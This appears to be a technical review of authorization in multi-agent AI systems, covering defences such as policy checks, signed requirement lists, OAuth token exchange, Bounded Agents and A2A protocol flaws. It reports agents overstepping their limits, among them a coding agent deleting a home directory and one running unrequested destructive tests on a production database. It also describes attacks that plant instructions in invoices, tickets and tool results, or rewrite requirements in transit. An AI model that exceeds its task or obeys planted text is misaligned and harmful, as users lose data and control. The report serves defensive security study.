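*MasDrift* presents an incident with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a real case of authorization drift. According to the paper, a user asked Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory.

OpenAI describes a different cause. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, on "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions by GPT-5.6. According to Sottiaux, they most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access and turned off both the sandbox, which confines it to part of the computer, and an automatic review of its actions. The model tried to change HOME, a setting that stores the home directory's location, so that it could use a temporary folder. It then deleted the home directory by mistake.

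The statement mentions neither a sub-agent nor a lost instruction. A sub-agent may still have made the mistake, but the statement describes a technical error with no safeguard to stop it, and a perfectly worded handoff might not have helped. The incident is therefore weak evidence for authorization drift.

OpenAI's explanation may not cover every report. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one user who lost nearly every file on a Mac, which fits the explanation. It also describes a user who lost a production database after the model ran destructive tests that nobody had requested, which looks more like an agent exceeding its task than a mistake with a folder name. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and promised extra safeguards. According to Slashdot, Sottiaux acknowledged that the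 system should not behave this way even in full-access mode.

Vaughan found no reported deletion in which the sandbox or approval steps were on. Under the "Auto" preset in OpenAI's documentation, Codex can edit files in its working directory but must ask before editing files elsewhere. For a user working in a project folder, that check would probably have stopped the deletion of the home directory, however the agent interpreted its instructions.

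### Returning to the request or passing a policy along

*MasDrift* tests two defences that check every tool call before it takes effect. Both start with a separate model that reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes one rule for each tool. For the vendor-payment task, the rules include:

```
draft_payment_authorization_batch   allowed now
issue_vendor_payment                only after the user approves
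search_policy_manual                never during this task
```

Each rule also has a scope, such as this week's pending payments. The software checks each call against its rule, then allows it, asks the user to confirm it, or refuses it. If the scope and the approval stage require different results, the software applies the stricter one.

The first defence, called Source, keeps these rules outside the agents' conversation and checks every call against them. A supervisor can forget to mention the approval, but the rule for `issue_vendor_payment` stays the same. The second defence, called Chain, sends the rules along with the task. At each handoff, a model may narrow them for the next agent but may never widen them:

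*P*ₖ ⊑ … ⊑ *P*₁ ⊑ *P*₀

*P*₀ is the original policy, *P*ₖ is the policy after *k* handoffs, and ⊑ means "no more permissive than". Access tokens whose scope narrows at each handoff follow the same principle.

The table gives the percentage of tasks with an unauthorized action and the percentage completed, averaged over the eight multi-agent structures.

| Model | Unauthorized: none | Source | Chain | Completed: none | Source | Chain |
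|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 89.7 | 57.9 |

Chain almost eliminated unauthorized actions, but partly by stopping legitimate work. It blocked 7 to 55 percent of the calls the tasks required, while Source blocked at most 3.5 percent.

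Chain blocks so much because an agent has to decide what later agents will need before they have started. The model that narrows the policy receives the inherited rules and the next assignment, but not the original request. Suppose a supervisor delegates "check the invoices against the purchase orders" and the model switches off the drafting tool, which that assignment does not seem to need. If a later agent has to prepare the batch the employee asked for, the software must refuse. No later agent can restore the permission, because agents are not allowed to widen their authority.

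Source looks weaker in the table than it would be with an attentive user. The experiment had no user, so the software automatically approved every confirmation request, and most of the remaining unauthorized actions followed such an approval. When the researchers recalculated the results as if the user had refused every request, unauthorized actions fell to 0.1 percent or less with every model. Completion fell by a further 5.8 points for Sol and about one point or less for the others. Real users would fall somewhere between these extremes, and a user who approves everything out of habit would get only the protection shown in the table.

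For work inside one company, Source is clearly the better of the two. It is harder to apply when a supplier's agent takes the final action, because the supplier's software would need the original request or a trustworthy way to consult the company's rules. Source also depends on a model reading the request correctly at the start. It handled required and reserved calls correctly about 98 to 99 percent of the time, but the tasks had explicit restrictions and nobody had tampered with the requests.

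### Signed requirement lists

Software can check more than individual tool calls if someone first turns the user's requirements into a form it can evaluate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested a list in which each item contains a quote from the request and a matching rule. An item for the payment workflow might look like this:

```
quote:  "issue nothing before the finance manager approves"
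rule:   if released = 1, then approved = 1
```

The orchestrator writes the list. Ordinary software confirms that each quote appears in the request and signs the list so any later change can be detected. Two workers propose parts of a decision, and a fourth agent, the merger, combines them. The software checks the decision against every rule before it takes effect. If the decision breaks a rule, the merger gets one chance to repair it. If the repair fails, the system refuses to act.

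The researchers compared this with an unsigned, structured list that no software checks. They invented 48 tasks, each with three settings to choose and two mandatory requirements. An attacker either rewrote a requirement in transit (the tampering described in the previous section), planted a false revision in a tool result, or told the merger that a requirement was only advisory. A decision counts as unsafe if it takes effect and violates an original requirement.

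| Unsafe decisions (%) | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, structured list | 56.2 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| No attack, signed list | 14.6 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| Attack after signing, structured list | 69.4 | 41.7 | 51.4 |
| Attack after signing, signed list | 9.0 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Attack before signing, signed list | 37.5 | 63.9 | 97.2 |

The Qwen3-8B figures for attacks after signing are averages across all three attacks. The figures for the other two models cover only the rewriting and the false tool result, on 36 tasks.

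The fall from 69.4 to 9.0 percent is large, but the system did not get better at making decisions. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B decided correctly in 43.8 percent of runs with either kind of list. With signed lists, it refused to act in 39.6 percent of runs, which replaced many bad decisions with no decision. For a payment, refusing is usually better than making a bad decision, provided that someone is available to handle the refusals.

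For the other two models, the benefit came entirely from stopping the rewriting. Signed lists allowed no unsafe decisions under that attack. Without the signature, the checker enforced the forged requirement, and the three models made unsafe decisions in 50 to 92 percent of runs. When nobody attacked, the signed lists gave slightly worse results than the structured ones because the software sometimes enforced a requirement the orchestrator had extracted incorrectly. Correct decisions also fell, from 97 to 64 percent with gpt-oss-20b and from 92 to 78 percent with gemma-4-12b. Part of the drop for gpt-oss-20b came from lists in an unusable format.

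A smaller test used GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, on 12 tasks. Under rewriting, 58 percent of decisions were unsafe with the structured list and none were unsafe with the signed list. But when the attack came before signing, 75 percent were unsafe with the signed list.

The attack before signing needs only one extra line in the text that the orchestrator reads, such as a claim that the user has withdrawn a requirement. The orchestrator then omits or changes that requirement, and the software signs the result. Checking the quotes against the text does not catch this, because the attacker's line really is there. Under this attack, every unsafe decision made with a signed list came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it.

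Wang, Goyal and colleagues found the same dependence on correct contents in tests without an attacker. When they labelled each sensitive fact with the audiences allowed to see it, disclosures fell to 0 of 48 with both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B. With 30 percent of the labels wrong, GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 11 cases and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 15. With the labels reversed, the counts were 44 and 38. The researchers took the correct labels from their own answer key, whereas a company would have to extract them from real requests.

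Chen and colleagues therefore added a check before signing. It searches the request for words such as "must" and blocks signing if the list does not cover the sentences that contain them. The check blocked every unsafe decision from the attack, but it also blocked 45.8 percent of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1 percent with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2 percent with gemma-4-12b.

Many of the requests that the check refused would have gone wrong anyway. Of the 22 refused with Qwen3-8B, 7 would have led to unsafe decisions, 11 had already ended in failure or refusal, and 4 would have produced a correct decision. With the check, correct decisions fell by 8.3 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.8 for gpt-oss-20b and not at all for gemma-4-12b.

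The perfect blocking rate is a best case because the researchers took some of the check's word lists from the same fixed templates they used for the attacks, and did not test an attacker who rephrased the line to avoid those words. The method also works only for requirements that software can evaluate. "Issue nothing before the finance manager approves" is easy to turn into a rule about two recorded facts, but an instruction to share no more with the supplier than it needs still requires someone to judge what the supplier needs.

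## Whose authority an agent uses after several handoffs

A signed list of requirements can stop a bad batch, but the accounting system also has to decide whether to accept the call that creates a batch. The call comes from the payment agent, which got the job from the orchestrator, which got it from an employee. The right decision depends partly on what that employee is allowed to do, but the call may contain no information about the employee.

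Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what the requester may do. Delegation lets one party use part of another's authority. Much business software handles delegation through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service through an access token instead of a password. An undated article from the technology publisher O'Reilly points out that this design suits a person who clicks "Allow" once for a single program. It does not settle what should happen when that program gives part of the job to another agent, which then gives part of it to a third.

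### Shortcuts that hide who asked

The simplest arrangement is a shared service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. If the orchestrator, the intake agent and the payment agent all log in with the same account, the accounting system's log doesn't show which of them took each action. The employee's own permissions also no longer limit what they can access, so a clerk who isn't allowed to see executives' expenses can get them by asking an agent whose account has access.

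Developers can instead forward the user's token unchanged. The orchestrator passes the employee's token to the payment agent, which presents it to the accounting system. The accounting system can apply the employee's permissions, but the token has to cover everything that any agent in the chain will need, so every agent receives all of those permissions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), advises against tools passing on the tokens they receive. An attacker who finds such a token in a log file or crash report could use it to start a different transaction.

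A third shortcut is a broad, long-lived integration token. When an administrator connects one product to another, the first product keeps a token that works for every later job.

| Shortcut | What the accounting system can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The caller has the account's credentials | Which agent called, and for whom |
| Forwarded user token | The token belongs to a certain employee | Whether the employee, an agent or a thief sent the call |
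| Integration token | The token belongs to a certain product | Which person or task the call serves |

### The Drift token theft

Customers of the sales-software company Salesloft connected its AI chat agent, Drift, to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own clients. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to take data from those customers' Salesforce systems. The attacks ran from at least 8 to 18 August 2025, and Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

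ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities among the records taken with the tokens. Larsen, in *UNC6395*, reports that the attacker then searched the stolen data for further credentials, including passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. A customer could therefore lose control of systems it had never connected to Drift if an employee had once pasted a password into a support case.

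On 28 August Google widened its warning, reporting that the attacker had also compromised tokens for Drift's email integration. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

This was an ordinary integration failure at an AI product. The attacker used the tokens directly, without having to deceive a model, so a more robust model would not have helped. The case still matters for agents because an agent that works across many systems needs many such tokens, and whoever stores them becomes a target.

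### Exchanging the token at each handoff

An agent can avoid both forwarding and sharing by trading the token it received for a new one that fits the next step. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how. Their standard, RFC 8693, dates from 2020 and was not written for AI agents, but it has a field for most of what the payment workflow needs:

- The subject is the party on whose behalf the call is made.
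- The actor is the party making it.
- The audience is the service that should accept the token.
- The scope lists the permitted operations.
- The expiry is the time after which the token stops working.

Suppose the payment agent has received a job from the orchestrator, together with token 2 in the table below. To call the accounting system's MCP server, it sends the authorization server this request:

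```
subject token:  token 2, issued for the employee
actor token:    the payment agent's own credential
audience:       accounting MCP server
scope:          read orders, create drafts
```

The authorization server validates both tokens, applies the company's policy and issues token 3. The employee's original token can also name who may act for them, and the server can refuse anyone else. The lifetimes and scopes here are invented.

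| Token | Obtained by | Subject | Actor | Audience | Scope | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee's application | Employee | None | Orchestrator | Check vendors, read orders, create drafts | 30 min |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Employee | Orchestrator | Payment agent | Read orders, create drafts | 10 min |
| 3 | Payment agent | Employee | Payment agent | MCP server | Read orders, create drafts | 5 min |
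| 4 | MCP server | Employee | MCP server | Accounting system | Create drafts | 1 min |

None of these tokens can release a payment, so a payment agent that misread its assignment would get an error if it tried to release one. This protection comes from the scopes the company chose, because the standard allows the authorization server to narrow a token at each exchange but does not require it to.

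The fourth token also contains a history, with each earlier actor nested inside the later one:

```
subject:   employee
actor:     MCP server
             earlier actor: payment agent
                              earlier actor: orchestrator
audience:  accounting system
scope:     create drafts
```

If the payment agent had left out its actor token, the new token would have named only the employee. Jones and colleagues call this "impersonation", because the service cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. They use "delegation" only for tokens that name both.

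### What a thief could do with each token

Suppose that every service accepts only tokens issued for it, and that anyone who holds a token can use it.

| Stolen token | What the thief could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Start payment jobs in the employee's name |
| 2 | Ask the payment agent for drafts, skipping the supplier's vendor check |
| 3 | Create drafts through the MCP server with any bank account, skipping the payment agent's comparison with purchase orders |
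| 4 | Create drafts in the accounting system itself |

A thief who steals a later token can skip more of the workflow's checks but has less time to use it. In every case the thief gets only a draft, which the finance manager might still reject. A thief with the shared account's password could release payments until someone changed the password.

A thief might also try to exchange a stolen token for a more useful one. Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorization server does not require clients to log in, anyone with a compromised token can exchange it for others. If the server requires a login, a thief with token 2 would also need the payment agent's credential to get token 3.

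Audience restriction is what keeps token 2 from working at the accounting system. It depends on each service comparing the token's audience with its own name, which is the check missing from one of the flaws in MCP's TypeScript development kit. It also depends on clients asking for one service at a time. If a client requests a token with a set of scopes *S* for a set of services *A*, the token grants every combination:

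rights = *A* × *S*

An orchestrator that needs to read from the accounting system and write to the email system might request one token with read and write scopes for both. It would then hold four rights instead of two, including the right to write to the accounting system.

Binding a token to its holder makes a stolen token harder to use. An ordinary bearer token works for whoever presents it, but the holder of a bound token must also prove possession of a private key that never leaves its machine. Kasselman and colleagues describe one method in which the agent's identity token contains its public key. The agent signs a short-lived proof for each request with the matching private key, and the proof can include a fingerprint of the access token. A thief who copies the tokens from a log cannot sign a new proof. The receiving service still has to check the proof's audience, expiry and unique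 number, or the thief could replay an old proof.

Binding would not help if an attacker took over the payment agent through prompt injection, because the software around the model would sign the attacker's calls with the agent's own key. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires that the model itself never have access to credentials. Planted text therefore cannot get the model to reveal them, but it can still get the model to request a harmful call.

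### The confused deputy in a chain of agents

A token that names both the employee and the agent solves the original form of Hardy's problem, in which the system checked only the compiler's permission. An accounting system that receives token 4 can check the employee's permission as well as the agent's, and refuse the request if a clerk asks an agent to do something the clerk may not do.

Token exchange offers much less protection when the harmful instruction comes from someone other than the subject, because the tokens identify who started the task but not whose text influenced it. In AppOmni's ServiceNow test, where an ordinary user planted the instruction in a ticket, a token would have correctly named the administrator as subject and the record-management agent as actor, and the call would have passed. The same problem applies to the poisoned invoice, since the outsider who wrote it does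 not appear in any token.

Jones and colleagues specify that a service must base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A company following the standard therefore could not use the nested names of earlier actors to refuse all calls that had passed through a certain supplier's agent.

Two drafts from 2026, both proposals by individuals, try to make the delegation history more useful. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 lacks common rules for preserving and validating a delegation path over several exchanges, and proposes six ways to do it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aims to provide a consistent way to represent actors across different types of token. A2A lets agents describe themselves and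 exchange work, but it does not establish that the principal authorized a given action further down the chain.

### The ServiceNow impersonation flaw

Every token in the worked example depends on the first login. If an outsider logs in as the employee, the authorization server will issue four valid tokens that name the employee.

Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports a flaw that let an outsider with no account impersonate any ServiceNow user by supplying that user's email address. This bypassed the company's central login and multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. The outsider could then do whatever the impersonated user was allowed to do, according to ServiceNow's advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026).

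MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), is dated 12 January 2026 and lists two affected products, Now Assist AI Agents and the Virtual Agent API, which other software uses to communicate with ServiceNow's chatbot. The check was missing from a step before any model was involved, and its absence would have been a serious flaw even in a chatbot that followed a fixed script.

The agents made the consequences worse. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, reports that an attacker could trigger agents' actions under a stolen identity, including an administrator's. Security Boulevard adds that AppOmni's researchers could create a new agent with escalated privileges. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the agents' actions better than the failed login.

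Aaron Costello, who also ran the support-ticket test, reported the flaw in October 2025. ServiceNow had said the behaviour in the ticket test was intended, but it treated this flaw as a defect. On 30 October it updated most of the systems it hosts, while customers who host their own had to install the fix themselves. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### Narrowing authority with Bounded Agents

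Token exchange leaves it to each company to decide how much authority to remove at each handoff. *Bounded Agents*, the August 2026 paper by Muruaga, proposes fixed rules for this and a gateway outside the model to enforce them. At the start of a task, the company's software creates a signed record of what the task may involve. A scope in this record has four parts: the resources *R* that an agent may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the combinations of actions *X* that are forbidden. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

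*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

An agent that receives a task can use only the permissions that both its own scope and the delegating agent's scope contain, and it must follow the prohibitions in either. If the orchestrator may read orders and create drafts, and the payment agent's role allows creating and releasing drafts, the payment agent can only create them.

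Each task also has a budget with six ceilings, among them the number of handoffs, the number of irreversible effects and the total "blast radius", a score for how much damage the agents could do. Every resource *r* has a score between 0 and 1. An agent can reach only resources that are in its scope and whose score fits in what remains of the budget:

blast(*r*) ≤ ceiling − amount already used

The first formal result, Blast Radius Monotonicity, is that no agent can reach more than the agent that delegated to it. This follows because the receiving agent's scope is a subset of the delegating agent's, its ceiling is no higher, and it inherits everything already spent, so the set of resources that satisfy the inequality cannot grow.

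The paper's default settings are strict. The ceiling falls by 30 percent at each handoff, so if the employee starts at 1, the orchestrator gets 0.7 and the payment agent 0.49. The paper gives illustrative scores of 0.40 to a shared team document, 0.72 to a customer's personal record and 0.88 to a production database. The payment agent could use the document, but neither agent could open the customer record. An accounting system would probably score close to the database, so the payment agent could not use it even though its job requires it. A company can choose less strict settings, because the proof requires only that the ceiling never rise.

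There is a deeper difficulty with narrowing. The O'Reilly article describes a payer who asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, which a banking agent then makes. Ideally only the banking agent has authority to move money. But the same article also recommends that a sub-agent always receive fewer permissions than the agent above it, and under that rule the bookkeeping agent must have the authority to move money before it can pass any on. Muruaga's rules have the same consequence. The token chain above avoids part of the problem, because the orchestrator's token includes "create drafts" but works only at the payment agent. (The article's author is developing a rival type of delegation token, and so has an interest in how companies judge the existing ones.)

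The second result, Composition Soundness, concerns permitted actions that together cause harm. Suppose that for every forbidden outcome, *X* contains a pair of action types that the outcome requires. If the gateway checks actions one at a time against all earlier actions in the session, it will refuse the second action of any such pair, so no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome. Longer sequences can be forbidden in the same way.

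This would stop the three-agent leak of bank details described earlier, because the gateway would see the records agent's read before the email agent's send. It would also stop the ordinary monthly report, which uses the same two types of action. The company could declare in advance that the task needs both, but Muruaga's rules would then remove that pair from *X*, which would also remove the protection against the leak. The method works best when no legitimate task needs the dangerous combination.

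### How the rules performed

Muruaga tested the rules on public benchmarks. In the most demanding test, the software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker already controlled the model. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the results were:

| Type of attack | Success without the rules (%) | Success with the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100, depending on the setting | 0 |
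| Destroying data | 38.6 | 4.0 |
| Manipulating records | 90.5 | 12.1 |

Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used a type of action that the legitimate task also needed, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files because nobody had listed reading and then deleting as a forbidden pair.

In a second benchmark, the gateway blocked all 544 data-theft cases when that list was complete, but 39.9 percent succeeded when one pair was missing. The rules also did little to prevent harm from a single permitted action, and 60.4 percent of 510 such cases succeeded. A payment to the wrong account is one example, because the agent is allowed to create drafts and only the account number is wrong.

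The checks take a median of 0.05 milliseconds and 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, measured on an otherwise idle laptop and excluding the network, the model and any separate policy server. The larger drawback was that agents completed fewer tasks. Over 949 combinations of task and attack, the share of user tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the software refused them. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8 percent to 58.8 percent with approval and 50.0 percent with refusal. *MasDrift* found a similar drop in task completion with policies that can only narrow along the chain.

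Muruaga also ran 99 delegation chains of two to eight handoffs, and all gave the expected result. That is good evidence that the code follows the rules, but not that the rules suit a real company. All the benchmarks are synthetic, Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks, and the proofs have not been machine-checked. An attacker can also read data in one session and send it out in another, because the gateway starts a new history for each session.

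### The IETF's draft and earlier work on delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth so that a person can delegate authority to an agent. Muruaga treats this as complementary to *Bounded Agents*. The OAuth grant establishes who may act for whom, and *Bounded Agents* then narrows the grant at each handoff and compares each action with earlier ones.

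Kasselman and colleagues take a more conservative approach than either. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning running software that needs its own identity, and apply a combination of existing standards to it. Each agent gets one unique identifier and short-lived credentials. They reject static API keys, the fixed passwords that programs often use, because these work for anyone who has them and don't identify the caller. Within a service, they recommend transaction tokens, each valid only for one transaction with fixed details, such as an amount, so a thief who changed the amount would make the token useless.

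The draft is still a work in progress, not a standard. By 9 September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the July version by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which may still change a great deal. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* describes the group's task as fine-grained, least-privilege access control for software that runs across several platforms. The July version's reference list (IETF, 2026) also marks transaction tokens and the method for crossing between companies' authorization servers as works in progress.

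*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from Anthropic, already applies the framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement of the agent's identity. The agent presents this statement to the authorization server that protects the service it is trying to use, and gets an access token in return.

### Approval for one batch

An OAuth scope is a short label, so it can easily express "may write to the payments service". It is harder for a scope to express "only after the finance manager approves this batch", because that condition depends on a later event, a particular person and the contents of the batch. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests format allows more detailed permissions, but Muruaga notes that it still does not make a permission depend on what has already happened in the task.

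*Bounded Agents* handles approval with a separate single-use token. The token contains a fingerprint of the action, the resource and the inputs, so the gateway rejects it if any of them changes. The protection depends on what counts as an input. If the call is "release batch 4711", the fingerprint covers the batch number but not the invoices in the batch, so someone could add one after the manager's approval. To prevent this, the fingerprint would need to cover every account and amount.

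Kasselman and colleagues also want approval to reach the authorization server. In their draft, clicking "confirm" in the agent's window does not count as authorization. The server should send the user a request through a separate channel, such as a phone notification, and issue a new grant if the user agrees. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this fits poorly when the need for approval arises partway through a task. The payment workflow is further complicated because the approval must come from the finance manager, but the tokens identify the employee.

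The draft relies on a planning step to turn the task, usually written in ordinary language, into a list of permissions. How to do this is outside the draft's scope. As with signed requirement lists, if that step misses a restriction, every later token will lack it.

### Revoking work already delegated

Suppose the orchestrator has just obtained token 2 when, at 10:00, the company discovers that someone has taken over the employee's account. An administrator revokes token 1. Whether this also revokes token 2 depends on the implementation, because RFC 8693 defines an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the old token to the new one.

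If the payment agent exchanges token 2 just before it expires, and the MCP server does the same with token 3, the last token can keep working for up to 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 minutes after the revocation. If the authorization server never lets a new token outlast the old one, the limit is 10 minutes. If it checks the employee's status at every exchange, the limit is shorter still. A refresh token, which lets its holder obtain new access tokens, could extend the period much further. Jones and colleagues expect authorization servers not to issue one in most exchanges, but allow it for work that continues while the user is away.

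OpenAI advises security teams to treat stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Ending the orchestrator's task may leave the payment agent with a valid token, and revoking that token does not stop a job the accounting system has already accepted. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services subscribe to security notices, so that each can discard its tokens and stored decisions when an account is suspended. For the vendor check, the supplier would have to receive the company's notices and act on them.

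## Finding and trusting agents run by other organisations

The vendor-checking agent is the only part of the payment workflow that an outside supplier runs. The company can inspect its own intake agent's logs and rewrite that agent's instructions, but it can't do either with the supplier's agent. The company has to rely on what the supplier publishes about the agent, the messages that pass over A2A, and the contract.

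### The six stages of an A2A exchange

Lotfi and colleagues divide an A2A exchange into six stages, shown here with the vendor check.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The client gets the remote agent's Agent Card | The orchestrator fetches the supplier's card |
| Authentication | The client logs in by a method listed on the card | The orchestrator presents an access token |
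| Initiation | The client sends a message, and the remote agent replies or opens a task | The orchestrator sends vendor names and bank details |
| Execution | The remote agent works and reports its progress | The supplier's agent checks each vendor |
| Interruption | The remote agent pauses to ask for information or authorization | It asks for a missing company number |
| Termination | The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected | It returns its verdicts |

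A task may skip the interruption stage or go through it many times.

Authentication takes more preparation between companies than within one. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity tools for agents, explains that someone has to register the client with the partner's authorization server, then exchange and manage a secret, for every partner and every agent. An IETF draft would instead let a client identify itself by a web address where the server can look up its details and public keys. MCP's July revision already recommends this method for clients that have not registered in advance.

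Because A2A hides the remote agent's internal work during execution, the supplier can keep its data sources and fraud rules secret and can replace its model without consulting every customer. However, the client cannot tell whether the agent keeps the credentials it receives, or whether it consulted a bank before answering "verified" or made the answer up.

### How A2ABreak searched the specification

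Lotfi and colleagues asked whether an attacker could do harm while obeying every rule in A2A version 1.0.0. They assumed all parties follow the recommended rules as well as the mandatory ones, and turn on every optional protection, including signed cards. Any attack that still works must exploit something the specification leaves undefined.

Their method, A2ABreak, used Claude models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements, which they checked against the original text. Of these, 283 described how an exchange moves from one state to another, for example:

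```
working → (agent lacks a permission) → authorization required
```

A2ABreak used these statements to build a finite-state machine, a map of every state an exchange can be in and every permitted move between states. The map had 37 states and 76 transitions after duplicates were removed. A model then searched it for paths that violate a security goal in the specification. Finally, A2ABreak tried to refute each candidate path by looking for a rule that would prevent it.

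Five searches produced 17 different candidates, and the automated check accepted 16. Three of the researchers reviewed those 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, the precision is 11 out of 15, or 73.3 percent.

The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6 percent. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that a method finds. The score follows only if recall is 100 percent:

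2 × 0.733 × 1 ÷ (0.733 + 1) = 0.846

Recall can be perfect here because the researchers counted only flaws among A2ABreak's own candidates, so the score doesn't account for any flaws A2ABreak missed.

For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map. It proposed nine attacks over two runs, and all nine failed the same verification, mostly because existing rules prohibited them. The 11 confirmed flaws are:

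| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Nothing verifies the skills an agent advertises; the rules for trusting a signing key are incomplete |
| Initiation | A client can enter another client's conversation |
| Execution | Updates can continue after someone revokes access; the pieces of a result lack an integrity check; a task can change between a check and the action that relies on it; an agent may send notifications to an unverified address |
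| Interruption | A request for authorization can lead to excessive authority; the original user's identity disappears over several hops; agents can wait for one another in a circle; a paused task has no time limit |

These flaws are in the specification, and a product that follows it can still avoid them. AGNTCY points out that A2A deliberately leaves authorization rules to the people who build the agents. A developer can add a check that the specification lacks, but an agent without it also complies, and a client has no easy way to tell whether a supplier's agent has the check.

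### Entering another client's conversation

A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, so that an agent can take earlier tasks into account. Suppose the supplier's agent serves many companies, and one of its other customers is dishonest:

1. The orchestrator starts a conversation, which gets the identifier X. Over time it accumulates vendor names, account numbers and past approvals.
2. The dishonest customer logs in with its own account and sends a message that gives X as the context and leaves the task identifier blank.
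3. The server checks that the context and task identifiers are consistent. With no task identifier there is nothing to contradict, so it opens a new task in X.
4. The agent answers using the first company's history, and the new message becomes part of that history.

The intruder can read private information this way and can also plant false information. If the intruder's message says that an account has passed its check, the agent may rely on that the next time the company asks. The server never verifies that the caller owns the context. A2A requires this ownership check for tasks but not for contexts.

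The attack works only if the intruder knows the identifier. A long random identifier is hard to guess, but agents may reveal it. *Reference Grafting in A2A*, presented by Sakazi, Bruskin and Gelman at DEF CON 34, describes a closely related attack on task identifiers. The victim's agent refuses to share a task's contents but does share its identifier, which looks harmless. The attacker then lists that identifier as a related task in a new message. The server checks ownership when someone requests a task directly, but not when a message refers to one, so it loads the victim's task and returns the contents.

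The missing context check also appeared in version 0.3.25 of the official Python development kit, according to *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, in which amit-raut, a contributor to the A2A project, proposed a fix. The same report describes a second flaw, in which the kit used the address on an Agent Card without validating it, so a card could direct a client to a system inside the client's own network. A missing context check could do more damage where several agents look up conversation histories in shared storage by context identifier, one of three designs that engineers at Microsoft (2026) compared.

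Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server tie each context to the client that created it and reject other clients unless the owner has agreed to share. This should be fairly easy to add, because the server already identifies each client at login. Developers can also tighten such checks without waiting for the specification. For example, Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released* announces stricter per-user authorization for tasks in the official Java kit.

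### Losing the original user's identity

A2A identifies a caller when it connects, and the messages themselves do not include the user's identity. Each agent therefore knows only the agent immediately before it. In the attack that Lotfi and colleagues describe, one of the agents in the middle is malicious:

```
employee → orchestrator → supplier's agent (malicious) → subcontractor's agent
```

Suppose the subcontractor's agent needs access to a bank's lookup service. It marks its task as "authorization required". The supplier's agent does the same with its own task, and the request moves up the chain until the orchestrator shows it to the employee.

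The request seems to the employee to come from the orchestrator. A2A has no standard field for the agent that needs the access, the number of agents in between, or the person whose task started the chain. The bank's login service lacks this information too, so neither the employee nor the bank can make an informed decision. If the credential is passed back through the supplier's agent, that agent can keep it and reuse it.

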